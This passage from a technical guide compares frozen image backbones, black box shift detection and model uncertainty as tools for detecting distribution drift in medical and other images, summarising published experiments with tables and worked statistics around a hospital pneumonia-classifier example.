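A backbone's training task affects which details remain in its features. Five kinds of training are common.

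- **Supervised classification:** the network learns to predict labels. It gains nothing from details that do not help to separate the classes, but it does not have to remove them either.
- **Contrastive learning,** as in SimCLR: the network receives two randomly altered copies of each image and learns to give them similar vectors, while keeping the vectors of different images apart. This discourages features that respond to the alterations.
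- **Self-distillation,** as in DINO: one network learns to reproduce another's output for a differently altered copy of the same image, which has a similar effect.
- **Image-text training,** as in CLIP: the network learns to match images with their captions.
- **Masked reconstruction,** as in the masked autoencoder (MAE): the network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, for which it needs colour, brightness and texture.

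*Substance or Style* (Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) altered photographs in 30 ways, such as blurring them or shifting their colours, and trained a probe, a small network, to name the alteration from a frozen network's feature vector alone. The probe was right at least 93% of the time with each of the six frozen networks tested. A second experiment used broader categories, for which guessing would be right 10% of the time, and tested the probe on kinds of noise and artistic styles that it had not encountered in training.

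| Backbone | 30 known alterations | New kinds of noise | New artistic styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 94% | 61% | 42% |
| SimCLR | 93% | 60% | 54% |
| CLIP | 96% | 77% | 86% |
| MAE | 98% | 95% | 29% |

The results for noise and style fit the training tasks fairly well. MAE has to reproduce fine detail, and captions sometimes describe a picture as a sketch or a painting. SimCLR's features were weakest on brightness, saturation and hue, as expected, because it was trained with random colour changes. The probe classified 45% of images whose hue had been shifted by a fixed amount as unaltered. But SimCLR was also trained with blurring, and the probe still recognized blurred images about as well as with the other backbones. The alterations used in training are therefore only a rough guide to which changes a network's features miss.

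Frozen networks can register some changes that are too subtle for people to notice. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing in the features of 47 frozen networks. Using features from the best image-text networks, a linear classifier identified the level of each with more than 80% accuracy. Features from self-supervised networks (DINO, DINOv2 and the contrastive MoCo v3) generally gave the worst results. Some supervised networks, mostly those with the ConvNeXt architecture, also did well, so the training objective is not the only influence on accuracy.

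The researchers also tried to identify the camera's manufacturer after hiding 95% of each photograph, so that the subject could not reveal it. With nine manufacturers, random guessing would be right 11% of the time. With image-text networks, accuracy was always above 20% and sometimes above 30%, a level that no self-supervised network reached. Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the strong data augmentation in self-supervised training, which a later section discusses, but say they cannot be certain of the cause.

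Sensitivity to such traces has drawbacks for a drift detector. An image-text backbone may respond to an update to the scanner's sharpening software, but it may also respond when the hospital's archive starts compressing files more.

None of these experiments measured drift detection, which the next section covers. The researchers trained the probe on images labeled as altered or unaltered, so it could learn which features to use. A drift test has no such labels and has to find the change among all the features, as in the example with 768 features. But it can average over hundreds of images, while the probe has to classify each one separately.

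### Which layer to use

A network's early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, and its later layers to larger structures and objects. Most people take features from near the end, where a single layer can still affect which changes are detectable. SimCLR, for example, ends with a projection that compresses 1,024 features to 128. Rashtchian and colleagues found that a linear probe identified 88% of alterations before the projection and 72% after it. A much larger probe reached 83% after the projection, so the compressed features still contained some information that the linear probe could not use. Drift tests also differ in what information they can use. A test with a linear kernel responds only to changes in the features' averages.

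*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that using intermediate layers as well as the last one can improve detection of single unusual images. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports that the best layer for medical images depends on the type of image. Features dominated by texture worked best in some cases, and middle layers worked better for brain MRI.

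But *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that, on photographs of celebrities, intermediate layers responded less to a change in the mix of subgroups than the penultimate layer did. These results are compatible if a new scanner mainly affects texture, while a new mix of patients affects what the images show. A hospital concerned about both could combine features from two layers, but this would add irrelevant features for each kind of drift.

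### Preprocessing

Resizing can remove a change before the network receives the image. BiomedCLIP, a medical image-text network, accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a 1,024 by 1,024 X-ray to this size averages about 21 pixels into one, which removes much of the fine noise. If the new scanner differs from the old one mainly in such noise, the choice of network hardly matters. Software that adjusts the brightness or contrast of each image separately can also hide a change, in the same way as the network in the first example.

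Preprocessing can also create drift. Programs use different formulas to interpolate between pixels when they resize an image. Ramos and colleagues found that a linear classifier using features from the best image-text and supervised networks could distinguish four of these formulas with accuracy well above the 25% expected from guessing. If a software update changes the formula after the hospital has stored its reference vectors, the detector may raise an alarm even though the scanner is the same. The hospital should keep the original reference images so it can reprocess them with the new software.

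### Pooling and small lesions

Many current backbones are vision transformers, which divide an image into small square patches and compute a vector for each. A detector usually needs one vector for the whole image, so a pooling step takes either a summary vector that the network computes or the average of the patch vectors. If a lesion affects one of an image's 4,096 patches, that patch contributes only 1/4,096 of the average.

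In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five frozen vision transformers on 492,724 chest X-rays from three collections. They made a small change to half of the images and trained a linear probe to recognize the altered ones from the whole-image vector. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random altered image higher than a random unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

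Blurring a square of up to 8 by 8 pixels gave an AUC between 0.500 and 0.503 for all five networks. Adding a faint mesh that imitated lung scarring to about 0.1% of the image gave at most 0.527. Averaging over the patches instead of using the summary vector hardly helped with either change. Yet with the same networks, linear classifiers recognized an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and lung lesions in general with AUCs from 0.642 to 0.913. A backbone that gives good results on common diseases may therefore still miss a small change.

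The probe did far better when it received only the patches that contained the change, with an AUC of almost 1. This result is hard to believe for the smallest changes. A blur of 4 by 4 pixels shrinks to less than one pixel at BiomedCLIP's input size, but the AUC was still 0.998. The researchers also trained a network specifically to find this blur and gave it only the surrounding pixels at full resolution, and its AUC was just 0.685. The probe may have detected a difference in how the researchers selected patches from altered and unaltered images.

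A control experiment applied the changes directly at each network's input size. Neither the affected patches nor the whole-image vector could be used to detect a 4-pixel change. For changes of 16 and 32 pixels, the AUC was 0.69 to 0.99 with the affected patches and 0.51 to 0.90 with the whole-image vector. This still supports the idea that pooling dilutes small changes, though less strongly.

Real lesions showed a similar pattern. On 3,543 X-rays in which radiologists had marked calcifications, nodules and masses, the whole-image vector gave AUCs between 0.562 and 0.862, and the patches inside the marked areas gave at least 0.899. Part of this gap could arise because the comparison areas matched the lesions in size but were placed at random, so the probe may have learned where lesions usually occur. In any case, a drift detector is not given the locations of the lesions.

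A probe on features from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, recognized images with nodules with an AUC of 0.611 for small nodules and 0.854 for large ones. Suppose a hospital starts a screening programme and the share of X-rays with a small nodule rises by four percentage points. If the probe's scores are roughly normally distributed, their average would rise by only 0.016 standard deviations. Even a test on this one score would need about 60,000 images from before the change and as many from after it to detect the change 80% of the time. For the same increase in large nodules, it would need about 4,400 from each period.

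Training on medical images may make a backbone better for diagnosis but less sensitive to changes in image quality. RAD-DINO and DINOv2 have the same architecture and similar training methods, but RAD-DINO was trained on medical images and DINOv2 on everyday ones. RAD-DINO's whole-image vectors were better for all three types of lesion, with an AUC of 0.836 for nodules compared with DINOv2's 0.724. But for a blurred area of 64 by 64 pixels, RAD-DINO's AUC was only 0.537 on one of the collections, while DINOv2's was 0.611.

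### Why the backbone stays frozen

Retraining a network changes what its features mean, even if its predictions stay the same. For example, if features 12 and 40 swap places, along with the next layer's weights for them, the network gives the same diagnoses, but a KS test comparing new vectors with stored ones would detect a change in both features. A hospital that takes its features from the deployed classifier must therefore recompute all its reference vectors after each retraining, and its detector may become sensitive to different changes. If the hospital uses a separate frozen backbone instead, the old vectors remain comparable with new ones.

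This matters most for models that update themselves with every batch of images. *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step detector for such models, using DINOv3, a frozen self-supervised network.

1. DINOv3 computes feature vectors for the new batch.
2. The software compares them with the vectors of recent images in a buffer, using centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly the features vary together in two sets.
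3. It adds up the drops in similarity from batch to batch, ignoring small ones, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

The second step begins by subtracting each set's average vector. A change that moved the features of all images by the same amount would therefore leave the similarity unchanged, although a test that compares averages could detect it.

Freezing a backbone keeps its features comparable over time but does not guarantee that they are sensitive enough to detect a change. Yuan and colleagues compared four versions of DINOv3, with 21 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The smallest was sufficient when the new images showed clearly different kinds of objects. On CORe50, where the kinds of objects stay the same but the conditions change gradually, only the largest version detected every change without delay.

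LargeMonitor also differs from the hospital's detector in that its comparison uses a buffer that always contains recent images. A slow drift can enter this buffer and become part of the comparison, so the hospital needs a fixed reference sample as well as a frozen backbone.

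## Which reference features detect which kinds of drift?

Researchers compare features for drift detection by simulating a change, running a test on windows of changed images, and counting how often it raises an alarm. This detection rate depends on the features, but also on the test, the window size and which changes the researchers simulate.

### Digits and small photographs

The medical studies below build on experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, who compared features on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They simulated ten changes and tested at an alpha of 0.05. Some changes added noise or rotated, moved and enlarged the images. Others removed images of one class (a label shift) or added small alterations computed to make a classifier fail (adversarial changes). The table shows the share of all simulated changes that each combination of features and test detected.

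| Features | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 28% | 55% |
| PCA | 36% | 54% | 38% | 55% |
| Untrained encoder | 33% | 56% | 43% | 61% |
| Trained encoder | 38% | 55% | 38% | 59% |
| Classifier's class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 35% | 50% |

KS tests on the classifier's ten class probabilities did best, detecting 79% of the changes with 10,000 images. But the same probabilities did worse than the untrained encoder when the test was MMD, so the ranking of features depends on the test.

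The probabilities also contained more information than the predicted classes. A test that compared only how often the classifier predicted each class detected 22% of the changes with 100 images. Noise can lower the classifier's confidence in a digit from 99% to 60% without changing the predicted class, and this test would miss that drop.

Rabanser and colleagues attribute their best results to "pre-trained classifiers". Their classifier was a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, which they had trained on the same image collection and ten classes that they then monitored. The hospital's equivalent is its deployed pneumonia classifier, rather than the general backbone, such as CLIP or DINOv2, that many readers would now take the phrase to mean. The study did not test any network trained on other images, so it cannot show whether one would have done better or worse.

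The results for individual changes suggest that outputs and other features are better at detecting different changes. With 1,000 images, KS on the class probabilities detected adversarial changes in 83% of tests, compared with 40% for MMD on the untrained encoder. The encoder did better on strong noise, with 100% against 87%. Each of these rates comes from only 30 tests, so the difference on noise is four tests and could be chance. Neither method was good at detecting the removal of images from one class (40% and 30%), though this change affects at most about a tenth of the images.

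### How black box shift detection works

In 2018, Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed testing the deployed classifier's outputs for drift, a method they called black box shift detection (BBSD). The method needs no access to the classifier's weights or internal features. Their argument concerns label shift, where the images within each class look the same as before.

Suppose the hospital's classifier flags 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If a share q of patients has pneumonia, then

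share flagged = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.7q.

When pneumonia rises from 2% to 6% of patients, the share flagged rises from 11.4% to 14.2%. Any change in q changes the share flagged, even though the classifier makes many mistakes. For several classes, the same relation is

P(prediction) = C × P(Y),

where the matrix C contains the probability of each prediction for each true class. If C is invertible, the distribution of predictions changes whenever the class shares do. The condition fails for a classifier that flags 10% of both groups, because it would flag 10% of all X-rays however common pneumonia became.

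This guarantee does not cover how many images the test needs. If the hospital compared only the shares of images flagged, it would need about 2,200 images on each side to detect the rise from 11.4% to 14.2% in four out of five attempts. BBSD usually compares the class probabilities, which hold more information. It runs one KS test per class and applies the Bonferroni correction. With two classes, the second probability is always 1 minus the first, so the second test repeats the first, and the correction makes BBSD slightly stricter than necessary.

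BBSD has no such guarantee for covariate shift. A new scanner may change many features of an image without changing the overall distribution of pneumonia scores. Rabanser and colleagues found that BBSD often detected other kinds of shift too, but many of the changes they tested made the objects harder to recognize, which tends to change a classifier's probabilities.

### Five backbones on medical images

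Roschewitz and colleagues provide the most informative comparison for a hospital, because they varied the backbone while keeping the test the same. They compared BBSD with MMD on features from five versions of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18:

- a network with random weights;
- a network trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection;
- the deployed classifier itself;
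- a network trained with SimCLR on ImageNet, without using the labels;
- a network trained with SimCLR on the same kind of medical image as in the test.

Roschewitz and colleagues reduced the features to 32 principal components before each MMD test. The classifiers' tasks were to detect pneumonia in two chest X-ray collections, grade breast density in a mammography collection, and detect diabetic retinopathy in a mixture of three collections of retinal photographs. For every simulated change and window size, the researchers drew 200 pairs, each made up of a reference sample and a window.

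BBSD was clearly better than the feature-based tests at detecting label shift. Even with windows of 1,000 images, the feature-based tests detected fewer than half of these changes on average. The feature-based tests were better at detecting covariate shift. On mammograms from 250 examinations, BBSD detected 25% of the changes in the mix of scanners, while every feature-based test except the one with random weights detected at least 80%.

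BBSD also detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women on chest X-rays, hardly more than false alarms would produce. One of these changes lowered the share of women from 44% to 25%. If the pneumonia scores of women and men have a KS gap of g points, moving 19% of the images from one group to the other produces a gap of 0.19 × g. With 2,000 reference images, a window of 1,000 and two class probabilities, BBSD needs a gap of about 5.7 points to detect the change. The KS gap between women's and men's scores would therefore have to be about 30 points, and an accurate pneumonia classifier is unlikely to score them so differently. Features that record breast tissue or body shape can separate the two groups much better.

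The two backbones trained with SimCLR detected changes in the share of women in 85% of tests on average with windows of 250 images, and in every test with 1,000. Features from the deployed classifier and the supervised ImageNet network missed the change from 44% to 25% women even in large windows.

The two ImageNet networks share an architecture and a set of training images, so SimCLR's advantage over the other must come from how it was trained. SimCLR trained on ImageNet sometimes even beat SimCLR trained on medical images, especially when the change was subtle and the window small. A hospital can therefore start with a publicly available network instead of training its own.

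These results support only limited conclusions about self-supervised training in general, because all the self-supervised ResNets used SimCLR. The only other self-supervised model was RetFound, a masked autoencoder that Roschewitz and colleagues added for the retinal images, where it did about as well as SimCLR. A supervised network could also have done poorly because the reduction to 32 components discarded information about the patient's sex that its features contained. The retinal images used to simulate scanner changes came from three collections, in India, France and the United States, so they differed in more than the camera. Near-perfect detection on them is therefore weak evidence that the test would detect a new camera in the same clinic.

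### Running both detectors and naming the change

Nobody knows in advance which type of shift will occur, so Roschewitz and colleagues combined BBSD with MMD on self-supervised features. For a classifier with C classes, BBSD gives C p-values and MMD gives one. The combined detector raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below alpha / (C + 1). With windows of 1,000 images, it detected nearly every simulated change more than 80% of the time.

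Adding the second test reduces BBSD's sensitivity only slightly. For a two-class model with 2,000 reference images and a window of 500, the KS gap that triggers an alarm rises from about 7.4 to 7.7 percentage points. The false-alarm rate stayed near 5%, except on mammograms, where both BBSD and the combined detector raised somewhat too many alarms.

After an alarm, a second procedure tries to identify the type of shift. In the pneumonia example, it would work as follows.

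1. The software estimates from the classifier's outputs how common pneumonia is in the window, say 6%.
2. It resamples the reference images so that 6% of them show pneumonia. This requires labels for the reference images but not for the new ones.
3. It repeats the MMD test with the resampled reference images. If the features no longer differ significantly, it reports label shift.
4. If the features still differ, some covariate shift must be present, and the software repeats BBSD. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, it reports both types of shift. Otherwise it reports covariate shift alone.

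The table shows how often this procedure both detected the change and named it correctly.

| Simulated change | Images in the window | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift, all collections | 500 | 85% |
| Label shift, all collections | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or source of images, all collections | 500 (1,000 for mammograms) | 89% |
| Patient sex and label shift, RSNA chest X-rays | 1,000 | 97% |
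| Patient sex and label shift, PadChest | 1,000 | 75% |
| Scanner and label shift, PadChest | 1,000 | 77% |
| Scanner and label shift, mammograms | 1,000 | 79% |
| Source and label shift, retinal images | 1,000 | 100% |

Step 3 of the procedure is weak because it treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the images look the same. If BBSD detects a scanner change that MMD misses for lack of statistical power, the software will report label shift, and staff may recalibrate a classifier that needs a different fix.

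The estimate in step 1 can also be wrong, because a scanner that raises every pneumonia score looks much like an increase in pneumonia. The software would then add pneumonia cases to the reference images until their scores matched the window, and report both types of shift when only the scanner had changed. The 89% in the table suggests that this was uncommon in the simulated cases, but a hospital should treat the result as a lead to investigate. The procedure also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, since it reports covariate shift for both.

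### Why a learned kernel did worse

One large study seems to contradict the good results for MMD. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, 2024) used 130,486 retinal photographs from several hospitals in California and found that MMD was worse than BBSD at detecting changes in image quality. A domain classifier, a network trained to tell old images from new ones, did best overall.

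However, Koch and colleagues used MMD with the deep kernel of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, which they trained afresh for each comparison, rather than with features from a frozen network. Comparing all pairs of images took so much memory that they shrank the photographs to 96 by 96 pixels for the kernel, while the domain classifier received 512 by 512. They then repeated some tests with a domain classifier that received the 96 by 96 images instead. The table gives detection rates after training on 1,000 images from each side of the comparison.

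| Change | Test images per side | Domain classifier, 512 pixels | Domain classifier, 96 pixels | Deep kernel, 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 100 | 100% | 94% | 40% |
| | 500 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only images of merely adequate quality | 100 | 81% | 45% | 15% |
| | 500 | 100% | 98% | 42% |
| Only one ethnic group | 100 | 84% | 78% | 35% |
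| | 500 | 93% | 89% | 100% |
| Only women | 100 | 8% | 7% | 12% |
| | 500 | 4% | 7% | 18% |

Resolution explains part of the difference on image quality, but the kernel still did much worse than the classifier on images of the same size. Koch and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because researchers have far more experience training classifiers than kernels. They also trained the kernel to maximize MMD alone, whereas Liu and colleagues maximized MMD divided by its standard deviation. With 500 test images, however, the kernel detected more changes in ethnicity and sex than the domain classifier did, although it missed most of the changes in sex.

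The changes tested on retinal images also suited BBSD better than those tested on chest X-rays. Poor image quality and other eye diseases both affected how well the classifier graded retinopathy, so they probably affected its outputs too. BBSD matched the domain classifier at detecting other eye diseases. But when the window contained only Latin American patients, who made up 69% of the original data, both BBSD and the deep kernel failed to detect the change. The domain classifier detected it almost perfectly after training on 2,000 images from each side of the comparison.

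How easily a shift in patient sex can be detected depends on the type of image. Koch and colleagues raised the share of women in a set of retinal photographs from 60% to 100%, about twice the change that SimCLR features detected on chest X-rays. Only the domain classifier detected the shift, in 79% of tests, and only after training on 30,000 images from each distribution. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, whereas a chest X-ray often shows breast tissue.

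The window sizes in the two studies are not comparable either. Koch and colleagues' 500 test images do not include the images used for training, so a hospital would need at least 1,000 recent images to run the same test. Rabanser and colleagues trained their domain classifier on half of each sample, which helps to explain why it detected only 21% of changes at 100 images. MMD on frozen features can use every recent image for the test.

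Roschewitz and colleagues cite the retinal study as evidence that tests based on MMD are less accurate, but that study shows this only for a kernel learned from limited data. Neither study compared MMD on frozen self-supervised features with a domain classifier on the same windows, so it is unclear which would work better for a hospital with plenty of recent images.

### The model's own features or a separate network

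A hospital that buys its classifier may not have access to the classifier's features. In *Drift Detection for Black Box Deep Learning Models*, Piano, Garcea and colleagues (2024) tested whether features from a separate network could replace them. They monitored a digit classifier, a photograph classifier, and a model that divides scanned invoices into parts such as the header and the table.

The windows held 1,000 images each, with a growing share of changed ones. Each window's distance from the reference was the Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a window with 10% changed images was further from the reference than an unchanged window.

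| Change | Monitored model's own features | Separate ResNet-18 | Image compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits instead of grey ones | 1.000 | 0.590 | 0.988 |
| Adversarial photographs | 0.603 | 0.654 | 0.648 |
| Coloured background on invoices | 0.975 | 0.822 | 0.878 |
| Picture in the background of invoices | 0.503 | 0.752 | 0.500 |

The separate ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 in the first two rows and on ImageNet in the last two. The image compressor is the encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and it was trained to reconstruct images rather than classify them.

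The invoice model's own features were the best at detecting a coloured background but almost no use for detecting a background picture. When 20% of the invoices had such a picture, these features had an AUC of only 0.536, compared with 0.983 for the ImageNet network. Piano and colleagues had found earlier that background pictures hardly affected the invoice model's accuracy, and they suggest that the model had learned to suppress them. This fits the chest X-ray result, where the pneumonia classifier's features were poor at revealing patient sex.

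A separate network is not always more sensitive. On the coloured digits, the ResNet-18 trained on colour photographs almost missed a change that was obvious in the features of the digit classifier, which was trained without colour. The ResNet-18 caught up when more of the images had changed, with an AUC of 0.954 at 30%. A separate network may therefore be adequate for detecting a scanner replacement that affects every image, but miss the early stages of a gradual change.

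### One set of images, several backbones

Comparisons of large public backbones often score single images instead of testing whole windows of images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares the two approaches.

Single-image scores can differ widely between backbones, as an audit of skin images shows. In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) used skin-microscope images from the HAM10000 collection as their reference and gave four frozen image-text networks 2,106 ordinary clinical photographs. For each photograph, they computed a p-value, essentially the share of 1,986 reference images that looked at least as unusual, and set aside photographs with a p-value below 0.05.

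| Backbone | Median p-value | Photographs set aside | Accuracy of a linear classifier telling the collections apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.004 | 83% | 99.1% |
| PubMedCLIP | 0.082 | 40% | 99.7% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 0.388 | 1% | 99.8% |
| MedSigLIP | 0.778 | 4% | 100% |

Most photographs looked highly unusual with BiomedCLIP, but with MedSigLIP the typical photograph looked more ordinary than the typical reference image. The network is not the only cause of this difference, because Akhtar and Tanveer also used a different measure of unusualness for each network, choosing the one that best predicted its errors. All four sets of features contained the information needed to tell the two collections apart, since a linear classifier could do so almost perfectly.

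A test on the whole window would probably have raised an alarm with every backbone. Without drift, the median p-value would be close to 0.5. A median of 0.388 implies a KS gap of at least 11 percentage points between the scores of the two collections, and a median of 0.778 implies a gap of at least 28. With about 2,000 images on each side, a gap of about 4 points is significant at an alpha of 0.05. With MedSigLIP, the test would detect drift because the photographs look too ordinary, which a rule that only sets aside unusual images cannot detect.

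The best backbone can also depend on the kind of change. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) modelled the features of ordinary street scenes and measured how well each backbone recognized altered or unfamiliar scenes. The table gives the share of changed images that a detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal images.

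| Backbone | Light artificial fog | Real rain | Real snow | Unfamiliar objects on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 67% | 22% | 3% | 37% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 52% | 58% | 34% | 59% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 83% | 58% | 28% | 46% |
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 36% | 35% | 4% | 16% |

Keser and colleagues scored images with a normalizing flow, a network that learns how densely the normal feature vectors fill each region. With this method, Grounding DINO, which learned to find objects described in words, did best on light fog and unfamiliar objects, but CLIP did better on real rain. The ranking could reverse when they used average similarity to the training images instead. On street scenes with artificially inserted objects, Grounding DINO missed 83% and CLIP 54% with average similarity. With the normalizing flow, Grounding DINO missed 2% and CLIP 43%.

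Even with the same architecture, training data affected which kinds of drift a backbone detected well. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels separated dense artificial fog from normal scenes with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for CLIP's ResNet-50, which was trained on more varied data. For real unfamiliar objects on the road, CLIP's ResNet-50 had the higher AUC, 0.90 compared with 0.76.

The weakest result in the table would still be useful for drift detection. DINOv2 misses 83% of the lightly fogged images but flags the other 17%, compared with 5% of normal images. In a window of 500 lightly fogged images, it would flag about 85 instead of the 25 expected in a normal window, and even a simple test on the number of flags would detect that difference.

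The choice of backbone can also affect which of two changes measures as larger. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used image generators to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 daytime street scenes, then measured the distance between the results and real images of the same conditions, using CLIP and DINOv3 features. Averaged over the four conditions, OpenAI's images were closest in CLIP features (46.5, against 53.7 for Qwen's), but Qwen's were closest in DINOv3 features (85.4, against 96.8 for OpenAI's).

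The disagreement was greater for night scenes. Of the four generators, OpenAI's produced the images closest to real night scenes in CLIP features and furthest from them in DINOv3 features. Ruck and colleagues still describe the rankings as consistent, which is true of their main comparison, since both backbones ranked all four generators ahead of two older rule-based methods. With only 40 images per condition, the small differences between generators could also be due to chance. For drift detection, it matters more that both backbones placed all the artificial night scenes at distances of at least 130 from real ones, while held-out real night scenes scored about 2. A hospital could use either backbone to raise an alarm, but should not use the distance to judge which of two scanner changes is more serious.

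### Is self-supervised training really better?

The chest X-ray results favour self-supervised features, but results on other kinds of images count against them. DINO and DINOv2 did worse than CLIP on real rain and snow. In the experiments by Ramos and colleagues described in the previous section, self-supervised networks retained the fewest traces of cameras and image processing. In *SSAFE* (2026), an MMD comparison clearly separated real from generated images with features from PE-Core and SigLIP2, two image-text networks, but not with features from DINOv2 or DINOv3.

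Part of the explanation may be that these studies tested for different kinds of change. A patient's sex affects the shapes in a chest X-ray, and self-supervised training rewards features that distinguish one image's content from another's. Compression, sharpening and the artefacts of image generators mostly affect fine detail. But this does not explain why SimCLR's features also did best on scanner changes. The choice of baselines matters there, because SimCLR was compared with supervised and untrained ResNets but not with CLIP or any other image-text network. No study here compares image-text and self-supervised backbones on windows of medical images with the same two-sample test.

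"Self-supervised" is therefore too broad a category for choosing a backbone. SimCLR on ImageNet is a sensible first candidate for X-rays and mammograms because researchers have tested it on both. An image-text network is a sensible second if the hospital is worried about changes in image processing. BBSD should run alongside either one because the feature-based tests missed most label shifts.

The hospital can compare the candidates on its own archive before it buys the new scanner. If the archive contains images from two existing scanners, staff can draw reference samples from one mix of the two and test windows from a different mix, run each detector 200 times, and count the alarms. They can also vary the mix of patient sexes or the share of pneumonia cases. With 200 repetitions, an observed detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a rate of 83% would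 not show that another backbone is better. The scanner trial measures how the detectors respond to differences between the existing scanners, but the new one may differ in other ways.

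## Can a model's own uncertainty reveal drift?

The hospital's pneumonia classifier already gives a probability for every X-ray, so the hospital can look for drift without a separate backbone. If images from the new scanner are harder to interpret, the classifier should produce fewer probabilities near 0 or 1 and more in between. An uncertainty-based detector scores how unsure the classifier is about each image and raises an alarm when the scores change.

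### Four measures of uncertainty

Most image classifiers end with a softmax, a formula that turns the network's raw class scores (logits) into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest measure of uncertainty is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the class the classifier chooses. Predictive entropy uses the probabilities of all classes:

H(x) = −Σ p(c|x) × ln p(c|x),

where the sum runs over the classes c. Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability, and largest if the probability is spread evenly. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.325 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), and an even split between two classes gives 0.693. With two classes, both measures rank images in the same order. With three they can differ: probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but an entropy of 0.67 instead of 0.95.

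The other two measures need several predictions per image. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training and runs each image through the network many times, with different neurons off each time. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. In both cases, the uncertainty measure is usually the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

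Several predictions for the same image can also be used to measure disagreement. Suppose three networks give pneumonia probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one X-ray, and all give 0.5 for another. The average probability is 0.5 for both X-rays, so the entropy of the average is 0.693 for both. The average of the three separate entropies is 0.448 for the first X-ray and 0.693 for the second. Subtracting this from the entropy of the average gives the disagreement, which is 0.245 for the first X-ray and zero for the second. The second X-ray may simply be ambiguous, while the first may be of a kind for which the training data did not determine the answer.

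### From scores to an alarm

The hospital can use a KS test to compare the scores in the window with those in the reference sample. Each image has only one score, so the test needs no Bonferroni correction, and a smaller gap triggers an alarm than it would with 1,024 features. A t-test on the scores is simpler but only compares averages. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tracks the change in mean entropy alongside MMD on features.

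Entropy can reveal severe damage to images quickly. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) monitored the entropy of a small network's predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of strong corruption. The test ranks each new image's entropy against those of a fixed set of clean images and accumulates evidence image by image. With 50 clean images, it detected the corruption within 20 corrupted images in 80% of trials, and with 20 clean images it needed 28 to reach the same rate.

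Other detectors do without a fixed reference sample. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a growing list of recent scores and checks after each new one whether it can split the list into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If so, it raises an alarm and discards the older part. For scores between 0 and 1, the basic version requires a difference of

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

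where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets the sensitivity. With δ at 0.002, the averages must differ by 0.26 if each part holds 200 scores, and by 0.09 if each holds 2,000. Common software uses a refinement that needs smaller differences when the scores vary little.

In 2023, Winter, Jourdan and colleagues tested whether better uncertainty estimates make ADWIN more useful (*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*). They trained a network on the first 5% of a data stream, fed the entropy of its predictions to ADWIN, and retrained it after every alarm on the original 5% plus the latest 1%. They compared a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of three networks, SWAG (which averages predictions over many plausible sets of weights) and ASH (which removes weak activations from a late layer).

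Of the seven streams, only Rialto consisted of images, which were segments of a time-lapse film shot in changing weather. For Rialto, the table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

| Uncertainty estimate | Without retraining | With retraining after alarms | Number of retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.532 | 0.537 | 43 |
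| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.534 | 0.553 | 48 |
| Ensemble | 0.505 | 0.527 | 45 |
| SWAG | 0.520 | 0.540 | 52 |
| ASH | 0.525 | 0.539 | 43 |

Winter and colleagues conclude that the choice of uncertainty estimate hardly matters, since the single network performed about as well as the others on most streams. SWAG's probabilities matched its accuracy much better than the others' did, but this did not make its alarms more useful. The ensemble took more than twice as long to run as the single network.

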